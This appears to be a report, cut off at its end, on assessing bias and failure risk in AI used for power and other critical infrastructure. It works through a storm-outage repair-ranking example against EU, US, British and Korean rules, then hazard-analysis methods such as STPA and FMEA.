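# Assessing bias and failure risk in AI for critical infrastructure, and the role of independent evaluation

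## Developers, operators and evaluators of AI in essential services

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems and services, such as power, water, transport and health care, whose loss would seriously harm the public. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies now supply the organisations that run these services with models that forecast demand, identify equipment that is about to fail and, in some places, adjust the equipment directly. A wrong output can cut off a hospital's power or leave one neighbourhood waiting days longer than another for a repair. Assessing a model before deployment means finding out how it can go wrong, how often, and for whom. It also means deciding who does the assessment, since the company that sells the model and the organisation that wants to use it both have an interest in a favourable result.

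US law defines critical infrastructure more narrowly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), Congress limited the term in 2001 to systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety. The federal government recognises 16 sectors, and private companies own much of the infrastructure in them, so federal efforts to reduce risk often depend on voluntary participation. Officials first tried to list the vital assets, and by 2006 their database had 77,069 entries, including petting zoos. Policy has since moved some way towards keeping functions going when individual assets fail. This approach is probably more useful for AI, because a forecasting model would not appear on a list of protected sites, yet its errors can disrupt a whole service.

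Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, switches and signals. The glossary entry *operational technology* (2016), from the US standards institute NIST, applies the term to programmable devices that interact with the physical environment or manage other devices that do. Examples include industrial control systems, building automation and transport systems.

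### Advice and control

The role of AI around such equipment depends on how close it is to the machinery. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight US and foreign partner agencies, sorts the uses by layer. Some controllers beside the equipment run small predictive models that balance loads or hold a process in a known safe state. A layer up, models use data from the supervisory system to alert staff to early signs of a fault. Higher still, they predict when a machine will need maintenance or recommend actions to the people in charge. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are mostly used in the business network.

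A model in a controller changes the equipment directly, whereas a person decides how to act on a model's alerts or repair recommendations. CISA and its partners suggest putting recommendations through the organisation's existing procedure for approving changes. They are warier of direct control because problems can escalate before staff notice them, and they would limit it where no human is in the loop. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

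Several current uses of AI are advisory. US Energy Department officials use it to look for weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). The South Carolina utility Santee Cooper is working with Google on forecasting, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Transport systems that use AI to coordinate traffic, mentioned in HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, are harder to classify because the model may either control the signals or advise the person who sets them. AI agents make the distinction between advice and control even less clear because they can act on their own conclusions. CISA (2026) reports that organisations increasingly build these agents into mission-critical environments.

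An AI model that only gives advice can still have a large effect on an essential service. Suppose a developer supplies a storm-outage model to an electricity distributor, the company that runs the local lines to homes and businesses. Before a storm, the model uses the wind forecast, the tree cover, the age of the poles and the records of past outages to predict which sections of line will fail. After the storm, it combines those predictions with the first damage reports to rank the repairs, and a dispatcher uses the list to send out crews. The model does not operate any switches, but with several hundred faults and a dozen crews, the dispatcher has little time to check the ranking against other information. The households at the bottom wait longest, whether or not the ranking is sound.

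### Why adoption is outrunning safeguards

A dispatcher's power to overrule the list is a safeguard only while there is still a dispatcher with the time and skill to use it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) raise this concern, among others, in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research institute. They argue that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. They want safeguards now because they expect people to have fewer chances to step in or reverse course as AI gradually displaces human labour, and fixes to become prohibitively expensive once operators have built AI into their systems. They cite the internet as a precedent, since utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

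They also point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI needs data centres, which need power, water and telecommunications. This is a practical worry for the storm-outage model, since the storm that makes the model useful could also cut off the computers that run it.

Pendleton and colleagues write that when a model fails at a bank, someone might get a needless fraud alert, whereas a failed AI-enabled control system at a utility might cut off power or water. This contrast owes as much to the type of use as to the sector, because the utility's system exercises control while the bank's model only gives advice. A bank model that froze payments across a region would be much closer to the utility case.

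The internet precedent is an analogy and does not measure how far safeguards lag, but other evidence points the same way. The federal government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed infrastructure providers to bring AI into their day-to-day operations, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). Congress's audit office, the GAO, found a basic gap in the federal assessments of AI risk to each sector. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says the official guidance did not have agencies fully measure how much harm an attack could cause or how likely one was. CISA's strategic plan of October 2026 mentions AI only briefly, as Geller (2026) notes in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, also sees industrial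 adoption moving faster than security monitoring, but Lee runs Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, and has an interest in the diagnosis.

### Who knows what

Up to four kinds of organisation handle a system like the storm-outage model. The developer builds the model. An integrator connects it to existing data feeds and software. The operator, here the distributor, runs the service and uses the model. An independent evaluator, outside both the developer and the operator, may examine the system and report its findings. An operator can buy a finished system, have a vendor adapt one, or build its own and so also be the developer.

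The developer knows what data went into training the model, which tests it did badly on, and what changed between versions. The operator's staff know the site, including which substation floods and which lines the official map puts on the wrong side of the river. Much of this knowledge isn't in any dataset. CISA and its partners observe that industrial sites often contain outdated, proprietary or one-off equipment, that data on rare safety-related events is difficult to capture, and that the operator's expertise is needed to fill the gap. The integrator knows how the model connects to the site's systems, such as what the software does when a weather feed arrives an hour late.

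Vendors and operators both have reasons to withhold information from each other. Vendors may be reluctant to explain how AI works inside their products, so the agencies advise operators to ask in their contracts for explicit details of the AI features, notice if the vendor discovers that the AI can give improper advice, and the ability to switch features off. Operators may not want a vendor to train AI on operating data that contains trade secrets, and a central store of such data would help an attacker plan a more precise strike. A developer could therefore test the storm-outage model on another distributor's outages without ever seeing the records of the network where it will be used. NIST has begun a guide intended partly to help operators specify their requirements to developers (Sheh and Stanley, 2026, *Concept Note*).

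An independent evaluator has no product to sell and no service to keep running, but it starts without the developer's knowledge of the model or the operator's knowledge of the service. It cannot learn from testing the model alone that the distributor's map is wrong, or from watching the control room that the training data contained no ice storms. What it can find depends heavily on the access that the developer and the operator each grant.

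### Bias and failure

A failure mode is a specific way in which a system can stop doing what it should. The storm-outage model might lose its weather feed and keep ranking repairs from yesterday's forecast, or raise so many false alarms that dispatchers stop reading them. Failure modes are easy to overlook. CISA and its partners give a fictional example of an AI system meant to detect generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk they list is that staff replace equipment too early, though a missed fault would surely be worse.

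NIST defines the risk of an event as a combination of its probability and the severity of its consequences, and the agencies adopt that definition. A failure that delays a dispatcher by five minutes every week may therefore matter less than one that cuts power to a hospital once in ten years.

Bias is a systematic difference in a system's errors or benefits between groups of people or places. Statisticians also use the word for estimates that are consistently too high or too low, such as those from a model that overestimates damage in every district. That is a fault, but it doesn't disadvantage one district relative to another.

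The same errors can make a model both unreliable and biased. Suppose a storm damages 500 sections of line across ten districts and the model correctly predicts 450 of them, or 90%. In nine of the districts it finds 440 of 460, or about 96%, but in the tenth it finds only 10 of 40, or 25%. The tenth district has 8% of the damage and 60% of the misses (30 of 50). An engineer looking at the overall figure would conclude that the model works, even though it misses three quarters of the damage in the tenth district. If repairs are ranked using the predictions, repairs for that district's residents will tend to start late.

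Bias and failure can also occur separately. If the model loses its weather feed and predicts no damage anywhere, it has failed without favouring anyone. If it predicts every fault correctly but ranks repairs by the number of customers each one reconnects, sparsely populated areas will consistently come last, which is a systematic difference in benefits without any malfunction. Measuring that difference shows how large it is, but not whether it is unfair, since reconnecting the most people first is a defensible policy. The operator and its regulator are better placed than the developer to make that judgement.

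### The 2024 Homeland Security framework

In November 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made a single request to developers that covered bias, failure and outside assessment. DHS and its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board published the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* on 14 November, according to Akin's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024). DHS (2024) had announced the board that April to advise the secretary on the security and resilience of infrastructure that uses AI. Its members included the chief executives of leading technology and infrastructure companies, and people from civil society.

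According to a fuller summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the framework is voluntary. It divides the dangers into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI, and it assigns responsibilities to five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector. DHS asked developers to test for possible biases, failure modes and vulnerabilities to attack. It also asked them to support independent assessments of models that present heightened risks to infrastructure systems and to consumers. Including consumers matters for the storm-outage model, which could serve some customers badly without harming the grid. Operators' responsibilities included strong cybersecurity and meaningful transparency about their use of AI to provide services.

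DHS intended the framework to change with the industry, according to WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024). In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of every DHS advisory committee (The Record, *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*), including the people who might have revised the framework. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) then abolished the board itself, effective 7 March, and closed the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration eliminated the legal framework for confidential talks between government and infrastructure owners in 2025, and that a replacement was under consideration in early 2026.

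The termination notice does not mention the framework, which seems not to have been formally withdrawn. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *DHS roles and responsibilities framework for Artificial Intelligence in critical infrastructure*, lists its status as "adopted" and shows no later event. CISA's *Partner AI Publications* has continued to list it, but this is weak evidence of support because the page also lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on taking office. The framework is best read as voluntary guidance that nobody is visibly maintaining.

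Morrison Foerster thought at the time that the recommendations might become industry standard even without further government directives. Official guidance has since adopted only part of them. The December 2025 principles from CISA, a DHS agency, cover testing, failure and security at length, but they expressly leave out fairness and bias and refer readers to NIST's general AI risk framework. A distributor that followed those principles alone would check the storm-outage model for false alarms and declining accuracy, but the principles would not prompt it to compare the tenth district with the other nine.

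## What laws and official guidance require

CISA's principles lack a fairness check, and no law fully makes up for that. The European Union (EU) comes closest. It will require developers of some infrastructure AI to examine their data for bias and test for failure, but the developers will do these checks themselves. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but only of the largest AI developers and only for catastrophic risks. AI law does not yet require most models that utilities buy to be examined by anyone outside the developer before they go into service.

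### Which systems count as high-risk in the EU

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Under the Act, the developer is a "provider" and the operator is a "deployer". The scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes providers based outside the EU, so a US developer that sells to an EU distributor has the same duties as an EU developer.

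Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Its critical-infrastructure entry covers AI intended as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A billing chatbot does not become high-risk just because a water company uses it. The developer has to work out whether its product is a safety component, and lawmakers changed the definition of that term in 2026.

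The change came in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Because the developer determines the intended purpose, a careful product description could keep a system from meeting the first test, but it would have little effect on the second, which depends on the consequences of failure.

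The European Commission, the EU's executive, takes a narrower view in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which focus on whether the AI itself directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. A pressure sensor in a water network meets this test, as does a system that adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic. Software that analyses traffic for staff without triggering any change on the road does not meet it.

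The draft is hard to apply to maintenance. Its general test for high-risk systems includes AI that detects needed repairs that could lead directly to physical harm if neglected. Yet it lists predictive maintenance for roads and gas pipelines as examples outside the high-risk class, because other safety measures remain in place. More generally, a backup that would prevent the harm counts against classifying a system as high-risk. This is reasonable if the backup is independent, but somebody has to check that the same storm would not disable both the AI system and its backup.

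A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a human oversees it, because the Commission classifies systems by their purpose and treats human oversight as one of the duties that follow. On the Commission's reading, the entry for critical infrastructure applies only if a member state has identified the operator as a critical entity under a separate 2022 directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one distributor and largely unregulated at another. An operator need not reveal its status to the vendor. The Commission suggests that the operator instead require compliance with the Act in its contract.

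A developer with a borderline product shouldn't rely too heavily on this draft. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also date from May, two months before the new definition. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*.

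### What the developer must assess

Article 9 of the Act requires a risk management process that lasts as long as the system is in use. The developer must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and then estimate and reduce them. Before sale, the developer must test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. The Act lets the developer choose the thresholds and does not specify, for example, whether a model that misses one damaged line in ten is good enough.

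Article 10 covers data and bias. The European Commission's *Article 10* summarises the standard for training and test data as relevant, representative and free of errors, but the full text requires freedom from errors only "to the best extent possible". Developers must also take steps to detect, prevent and correct biases that are likely to affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

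The storm-outage model's lower accuracy in the tenth district would not by itself breach Article 10, because a district is not a protected group. The developer would have to find out who lives there and how late repairs affect them. If many residents depend on electric medical equipment or belong to one ethnic minority, the lower accuracy could fall within the article.

Another part of Article 10 may help the tenth district more directly. In the version reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, data sets must take account of the specific geographical and functional setting in which the system will operate, as far as the system's purpose requires. A developer that had data only on another distributor's outages would struggle to show that it met this requirement. To comply, it would probably need records that the operator is reluctant to hand over.

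Under Article 15, a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the developer again judges what level is appropriate. The developer must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The system must also withstand errors and faults as far as possible, for example through backups or a fail-safe plan.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an operator or integrator takes on the developer's duties if it sells the system under its own name, modifies it substantially or repurposes it for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The European Union's 2026 regulation specifies what the original developer must then give the operator or integrator, including technical documentation, access for testing, and information on known limitations and failure modes. Authorities can fine a developer that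 refuses. But the developer has none of these obligations if it clearly specified beforehand that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and it can easily add that term to a contract.

Operators have lighter duties. They must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it performs. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use many kinds of high-risk AI, but it exempts critical infrastructure. The Act therefore does not require the distributor, which knows its neighbourhoods best, to assess whether the system will treat them differently.

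### Assessment without an outsider

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must carry out a conformity assessment, a procedure to show that the product meets legal requirements. EU product law often reserves part of this work for a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state, but the AI Act does not do so for critical infrastructure. Under Article 43(2), developers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include critical infrastructure at point 2, follow a procedure of "internal control" that "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", as worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*.

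The 2026 regulation did not change that rule. It replaced only the third paragraph of Article 43, which concerns products already covered by other EU safety laws. According to its preamble, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that outside assessors deal with. However, the Commission can extend outside assessment to critical infrastructure without new legislation.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out three steps. The developer first verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. It then examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI meets the requirements. Finally, it verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. A developer could complete all three steps without anyone outside the company running the model.

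A developer that assesses its own system still signs a declaration that the system complies. If an authority later finds that it doesn't, the authority can order corrections or impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But enforcement happens mostly after the system is in use, and only if someone checks. Developers register critical-infrastructure systems with national authorities rather than in the EU's public database, so researchers and customers will struggle to learn which systems exist.

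If the AI is also part of a product covered by another EU safety law, such as one on radio equipment, the developer instead follows that law's procedure, which may involve an outside assessor.

Technical standards would normally make self-assessment more demanding, because developers would have to meet figures and use methods that others had agreed. Most of these standards do not exist yet, so a developer that declares its system's accuracy "appropriate" has little to base that on beyond its own opinion. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

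### Other changes in the 2026 regulation

The European Union postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by other safety laws, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when their duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private distributor could therefore buy a system in November 2027 and run it for years without the developer ever completing the assessment. This exemption seems a bigger concession than the delay, since utilities tend to keep equipment and software for a long time.

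A new Article 4a makes it easier to look for bias. EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive personal data, such as health or ethnicity, which a tester may need in order to see who fares worst under a model. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data to look for bias in exceptional cases, and the amendment extends this permission to operators and to developers of other AI. A distributor could now check whether customers with medical equipment at home wait longer for repairs, provided that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. The article expressly does not oblige anyone other than developers of high-risk systems to look for bias.

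Article 4a also bars other parties from receiving or accessing the sensitive data. On a strict reading, a distributor could not use this permission to give an independent evaluator its list of medically dependent customers. The evaluator might then have to design the test and let the distributor run it, which is a weaker check.

Smaller companies, including a new class of "small mid-caps", may use a simplified form for their technical documentation. A specialist supplier of outage forecasts could well qualify.

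### General-purpose models

Some utilities will build on general-purpose models, such as large language models, which developers train for many uses. The EU has regulated these models separately since August 2025, and its enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to Mills. Developers of the most capable models can show how they comply by signing a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025.

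The Code goes further than Article 43 on outside checks. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test each of these models. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but the law requires developers to evaluate and reduce systemic risks whether or not they sign. The European Parliament notes that the Commission treats the Code as comparable to harmonised standards, but only the standards would create a legal presumption that the developer complies.

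These evaluations cover systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation. A model could pass all of them without the evaluator learning whether it can rank storm repairs. The Code also sets requirements for internal organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses one commitment that requires developers to state who is responsible for risk oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance. That commitment covers roles within the developer, so it does not by itself require developers to involve an outside party.

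### Federal rules in the United States

Private infrastructure companies face no comparable federal law. Sheh and Stanley's *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (2026), dated 7 April, is the concept note for a voluntary guide that NIST has begun, but no draft of the guide seems to have appeared. The guide is meant to help with testing and with the sector's need for predictable behaviour, explanations and safe failure. In one of the note's examples, staff watch for conditions outside the range in which they have verified a plant-monitoring system. Staff using the storm-outage model would need to do the same when an ice storm arrives and the model's records cover only windstorms. The note does not mention bias directly, but the guide will build on NIST's general AI risk framework, which treats managing harmful bias as part of trustworthiness.

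Stricter rules apply to the federal government's own AI. A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, gave agencies a year to put minimum safeguards around "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Safety-critical functions of dams and electrical grids are presumed to be high-impact. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their impact and monitor them. Someone who did not work on the system must review the assessment, but the reviewer can come from the same agency. Senior AI officials can also waive requirements. The rules cover the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal body that runs transmission lines in the Pacific Northwest, but not a neighboring distributor that is privately owned.

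Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security officials will build classified tests of cyber capabilities, then ask participating developers for up to 30 days' access to any model above a capability threshold before its first release to "trusted partners", who may include critical infrastructure firms. Participation is voluntary. The Federation objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that there are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. It wants federally funded research centres to act as outside assessors. Even with that reform, the tests would measure only how good a model is at hacking, so an infrastructure firm with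 early access would learn nothing from them about how reliably the model does the firm's work.

### State laws

Montana's Right to Compute Act (Senate Bill 212), signed in April 2025, applies to critical infrastructure facilities that an AI system controls in whole or in part. The operator must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The Act requires this policy after deployment, so it does little for assessment beforehand, and it does not require anyone outside the operator's organisation to read the policy.

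States have since turned to outside evaluation, especially by independent verification organisations, which a public authority designates or licenses to check AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) summarises the new laws. Illinois went furthest with SB 315, enacted in July 2026, which requires large frontier developers to have qualified third parties audit their catastrophic-risk assessments every year from 2028. Such an audit may well cover whether a model could help someone attack the grid, but it would not cover an ordinary utility model that repeatedly sends repair crews to the wrong districts.

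California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, created a way for evaluators to earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Organisations that want the title need the designation by 2028, but developers and operators do not have to hire a designated evaluator. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Together these laws may help a distributor that has already decided to pay for an evaluator identify those the state considers competent.

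Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, set up a pilot in which the state may choose up to five verification organisations to assess AI systems against standards set by the state. The pilot could in principle cover ordinary infrastructure systems, but it seems to impose no general duty on their developers. Virginia's HB 797 only lets a state commission study whether such organisations would be workable and useful.

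Two federal proposals, neither of which is law, would follow the Illinois pattern. Under a discussion draft from June 2026, a federal centre would license verification organisations to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require large frontier developers to undergo such an assessment every six months.

Kalkar and colleagues object that this legislation focuses on frontier companies and catastrophic risk, whereas the need for an outside check depends on how an organisation uses a model. In their example, one model both drafts emails and screens job applicants, and only the screening may warrant verification. Some of them work for organisations that promote or provide independent evaluation, so they have an interest in a wider market for it. Their argument is still a good one for infrastructure, because a small forecasting model used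 in a control room can do more harm than a frontier model used for accounting.

### Great Britain and South Korea

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, considers its existing framework adequate for AI and points out that licensed companies must already treat consumers fairly. Its *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026), published on 13 May, sets out good practice for everyone involved with AI in the sector, including developers, but adds no legal duties. The guidance has four aims, which are safety, security, fairness and environmental sustainability, and it warns that AI can introduce unintentional bias.

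Ofgem's approach is broader than the EU's in one respect, because it applies whether or not the model is a safety component. An advisory tool that neglected one district would therefore fall within it. But the binding obligations fall on the licensed distributor, and they reach a developer without a licence only through its contract with the distributor.

Ofgem is cautious about asking for outside checks. It says good governance should include "robust independent challenge", but a company's own board or management can provide this. Ofgem planned to ask for views on AI assurance in summer 2026, so firmer expectations may follow. It also offers a regular advice session for novel uses and has proposed a sandbox where companies could test systems before deploying them live.

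The high-impact category in South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is broader than the EU's critical-infrastructure entry. It covers AI that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields, which include energy, drinking water, transport and health care. The companies responsible must have a risk management plan, human supervision, and records of what they did to ensure safety. Under the Act, they should also try to assess the effect on basic rights and obtain outside verification or certification, but neither is mandatory. The government has announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

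| Instrument | Who and what it covers | Outside check | Force and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, critical infrastructure | Mainly developers of safety components | No, unless another product law requires one | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Yes, with exceptions; systemic risks only | Voluntary; July 2025 |
| NIST infrastructure profile | Operators and their suppliers | Not yet settled | Voluntary; concept note April 2026 |
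| Memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies' high-impact AI | Reviewer may be internal | Binding on agencies; safeguards due April 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Frontier developers | Government tests of cyber capabilities | Voluntary; June 2026 |
| Montana SB 212 | Operators of AI-controlled facilities | No | Binding; 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yes, yearly; catastrophic risk only | Binding; audits from 2028 |
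| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Evaluators and auditors | No duty to hire one | Designation by 2028, registration by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Up to five evaluators | Pilot scheme | May 2026 |
| Ofgem guidance | Everyone using AI in British energy | No; internal challenge is enough | Good practice; May 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies with high-impact AI | Encouraged | Binding since 22 January 2026 |

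### The storm-outage model as adviser and as controller

In the first case, the model only ranks repairs and a dispatcher sends the crews. The closest example in the European Commission's draft is a tool that predicts outages and warns the control centre. The Commission puts this tool outside the high-risk class because it is one precaution among several and a false warning causes no outage. The Commission's reasoning covers false alarms but not missed faults, much like the generator example in CISA's principles. A ranking that leaves a live wire in a street for two days could injure someone, and under the July definition a developer would have to take that risk seriously.

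Even so, the repair-ranking version is probably not high-risk. The Commission also excludes forecasts of grid imbalances because it sees no direct link to harm, though it concedes that errors in them can affect grid stability. Annex III separately lists AI that prioritises the dispatch of emergency first responders, but that term refers to services such as police, fire and ambulance crews and doesn't obviously include line workers.

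If this is right, Articles 9, 10 and 15 do not apply to the model, and the Act does not require the developer to compare the tenth district with the others, even though unequal accuracy would do the most damage in ranking repairs. General discrimination law may still protect some of the residents. In Britain, the distributor's duty of fair treatment would apply. Montana's rule probably would not apply, because the model controls nothing. The Illinois audit would not cover a company that sells only outage forecasts.

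If the distributor lets the model operate remote switches to isolate damaged sections and restore supply to the rest by another route, a wrong command could put current back into a fallen line while a crew is handling it. Because failure would endanger people, the model is a safety component under the new definition, and it is high-risk if the distributor is a designated critical entity. The developer might argue that independent protective equipment would cut the current in time, but would need evidence.

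The duties then change substantially. From December 2027, the developer of a new system must manage foreseeable risks, examine its data for harmful bias, declare the system's accuracy and plan for faults. The distributor must assign trained people to oversee the switching. In Montana, the operator would also need a risk management policy. The developer still assesses and certifies its own system.

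The European Commission considers an AI system high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution or shutdowns, even when people make those decisions. A developer of the repair-ranking model should therefore check whether staff will also use its damage predictions to decide which lines to switch off.

The distributor could also make the change itself by connecting the ranking software to its switches a year after buying it. Under Article 25, it would then become the provider and have to carry out the conformity assessment. It would need the developer's test results and list of known failure modes to do that properly. If the developer had clearly ruled out high-risk use at the start, the distributor would have no right under the Act to the results or the list.

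## Finding the ways a system can fail

The distributor needs a list of known failure modes before it connects the storm-outage model to its switches. This list usually comes from a hazard analysis, in which engineers work out how a system could cause harm before they decide how to test it. Without this analysis, a developer tends to test on whatever data it has. Testing on a hundred past windstorms will show how well the model predicts wind damage, but not what happens when a storm takes down the phone masts that carry the model's data.

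### Working back from the losses

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) start a hazard analysis from the harm rather than the model, by asking stakeholders which losses they find unacceptable. For the storm-outage model, the stakeholders include customers, line crews, the distributor and its regulator. They would probably name deaths and injuries, long power cuts at homes and hospitals, and unequal service between districts. Engineers who are used to equipment failures might leave out unequal service, but the method includes any loss that any stakeholder finds unacceptable, so one analysis can cover bias as well as failure.

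The engineers then list the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. A release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant is a hazard, but the wind that carries it towards a city is an outside condition, because the plant's engineers cannot control the wind. The distributor's hazards might include a live line within reach of the public, a hospital still cut off when its generator runs out of fuel, and faults in one district left unrepaired for longer than similar faults elsewhere.

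"The model ranks a fault too low" is only one possible cause of a hazard, so it doesn't belong on this list. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who name components this early tend to overlook other causes. For example, a live line also stays in the street if the model ranks the fault correctly but the dispatcher receives the ranking three hours late.

Each hazard implies a constraint, such as "no live line may lie within reach of the public". In the rest of the analysis, analysts look for ways the model's outputs, and what people do with them, could break that constraint. Each way of breaking it is a candidate for a test.

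### Systems-theoretic process analysis

The handbook's method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), assumes that accidents can happen even when every component works. In one of the handbook's examples, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. No part of any car had failed, but the motion of the ferries triggered the devices and disabled the cars on board. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

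Once the analysts have identified the losses and hazards, they draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions and what information comes back. In the storm example, the model sends a ranking to the dispatcher, who sends crews to the lines. Information returns through electricity meters, customers' calls and the crews' reports.

The analysts then take each instruction on the diagram and ask how it could cause harm. Thomas (2013) gives four possibilities: the instruction may not be given when needed, it may be unsafe, it may come too early or too late, or it may stop too soon or last too long. Later slides by Thomas (2020) expand the third to include instructions given in the wrong order. The table applies these possibilities to one instruction, "send a crew to the fallen live line".

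| Instruction | How harm could follow | Test it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The fault never rises high enough on the list for the dispatcher to send anyone | Replay a past storm without one district's meter reports |
| Wrong | The crew goes to a sound line while people walk past the live one | Replay a storm with known errors in the network map |
| Mistimed | The crew arrives before anyone has cut the current, or hours after the line fell | Delay the weather and damage feeds by an hour |
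| Held too long or too briefly | The crew stays assigned to a finished job, or the fault drops off the list half repaired | Close fault records early and see whether the fault returns |

Finally, the analysts look for the causes of the problem in each row. Leveson and Thomas separate cases where the instruction itself is unsafe from cases where a safe instruction is not carried out, for example because the crew's radio is dead. According to Thomas, accidents often occur because a controller has a wrong picture of what it controls. For example, a dispatcher may leave a live line until morning because the model's display led them to believe that the street had no current.

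Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that those methods found and many more, at lower cost. They developed and teach the method, and more independent evidence is hard to find. In a 2024 evaluation included in a list of publications kept by MIT, experts from five aviation and space bodies, including the US and European aviation regulators, applied STPA to real systems and identified both benefits and limitations. Thomas co-wrote that report too. It seems plausible that STPA finds more software-related causes, since it looks for them directly. Whether it costs less probably depends on the team.

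The closest published case to an advisory model may be *System Safety for Health Information Technology* (2025), by Thomas, Kim and colleagues, also on MIT's list. They applied STPA to the systems that advise doctors in the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The seven recurring weaknesses they found included two that a test of the software alone would have missed: feedback that staff received late or never used, and clinical rules that nobody was responsible for.

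### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method that starts from a system's parts. The team lists how each part can fail and what would follow. It then scores each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, commonly from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first. The scores below are illustrative.

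| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
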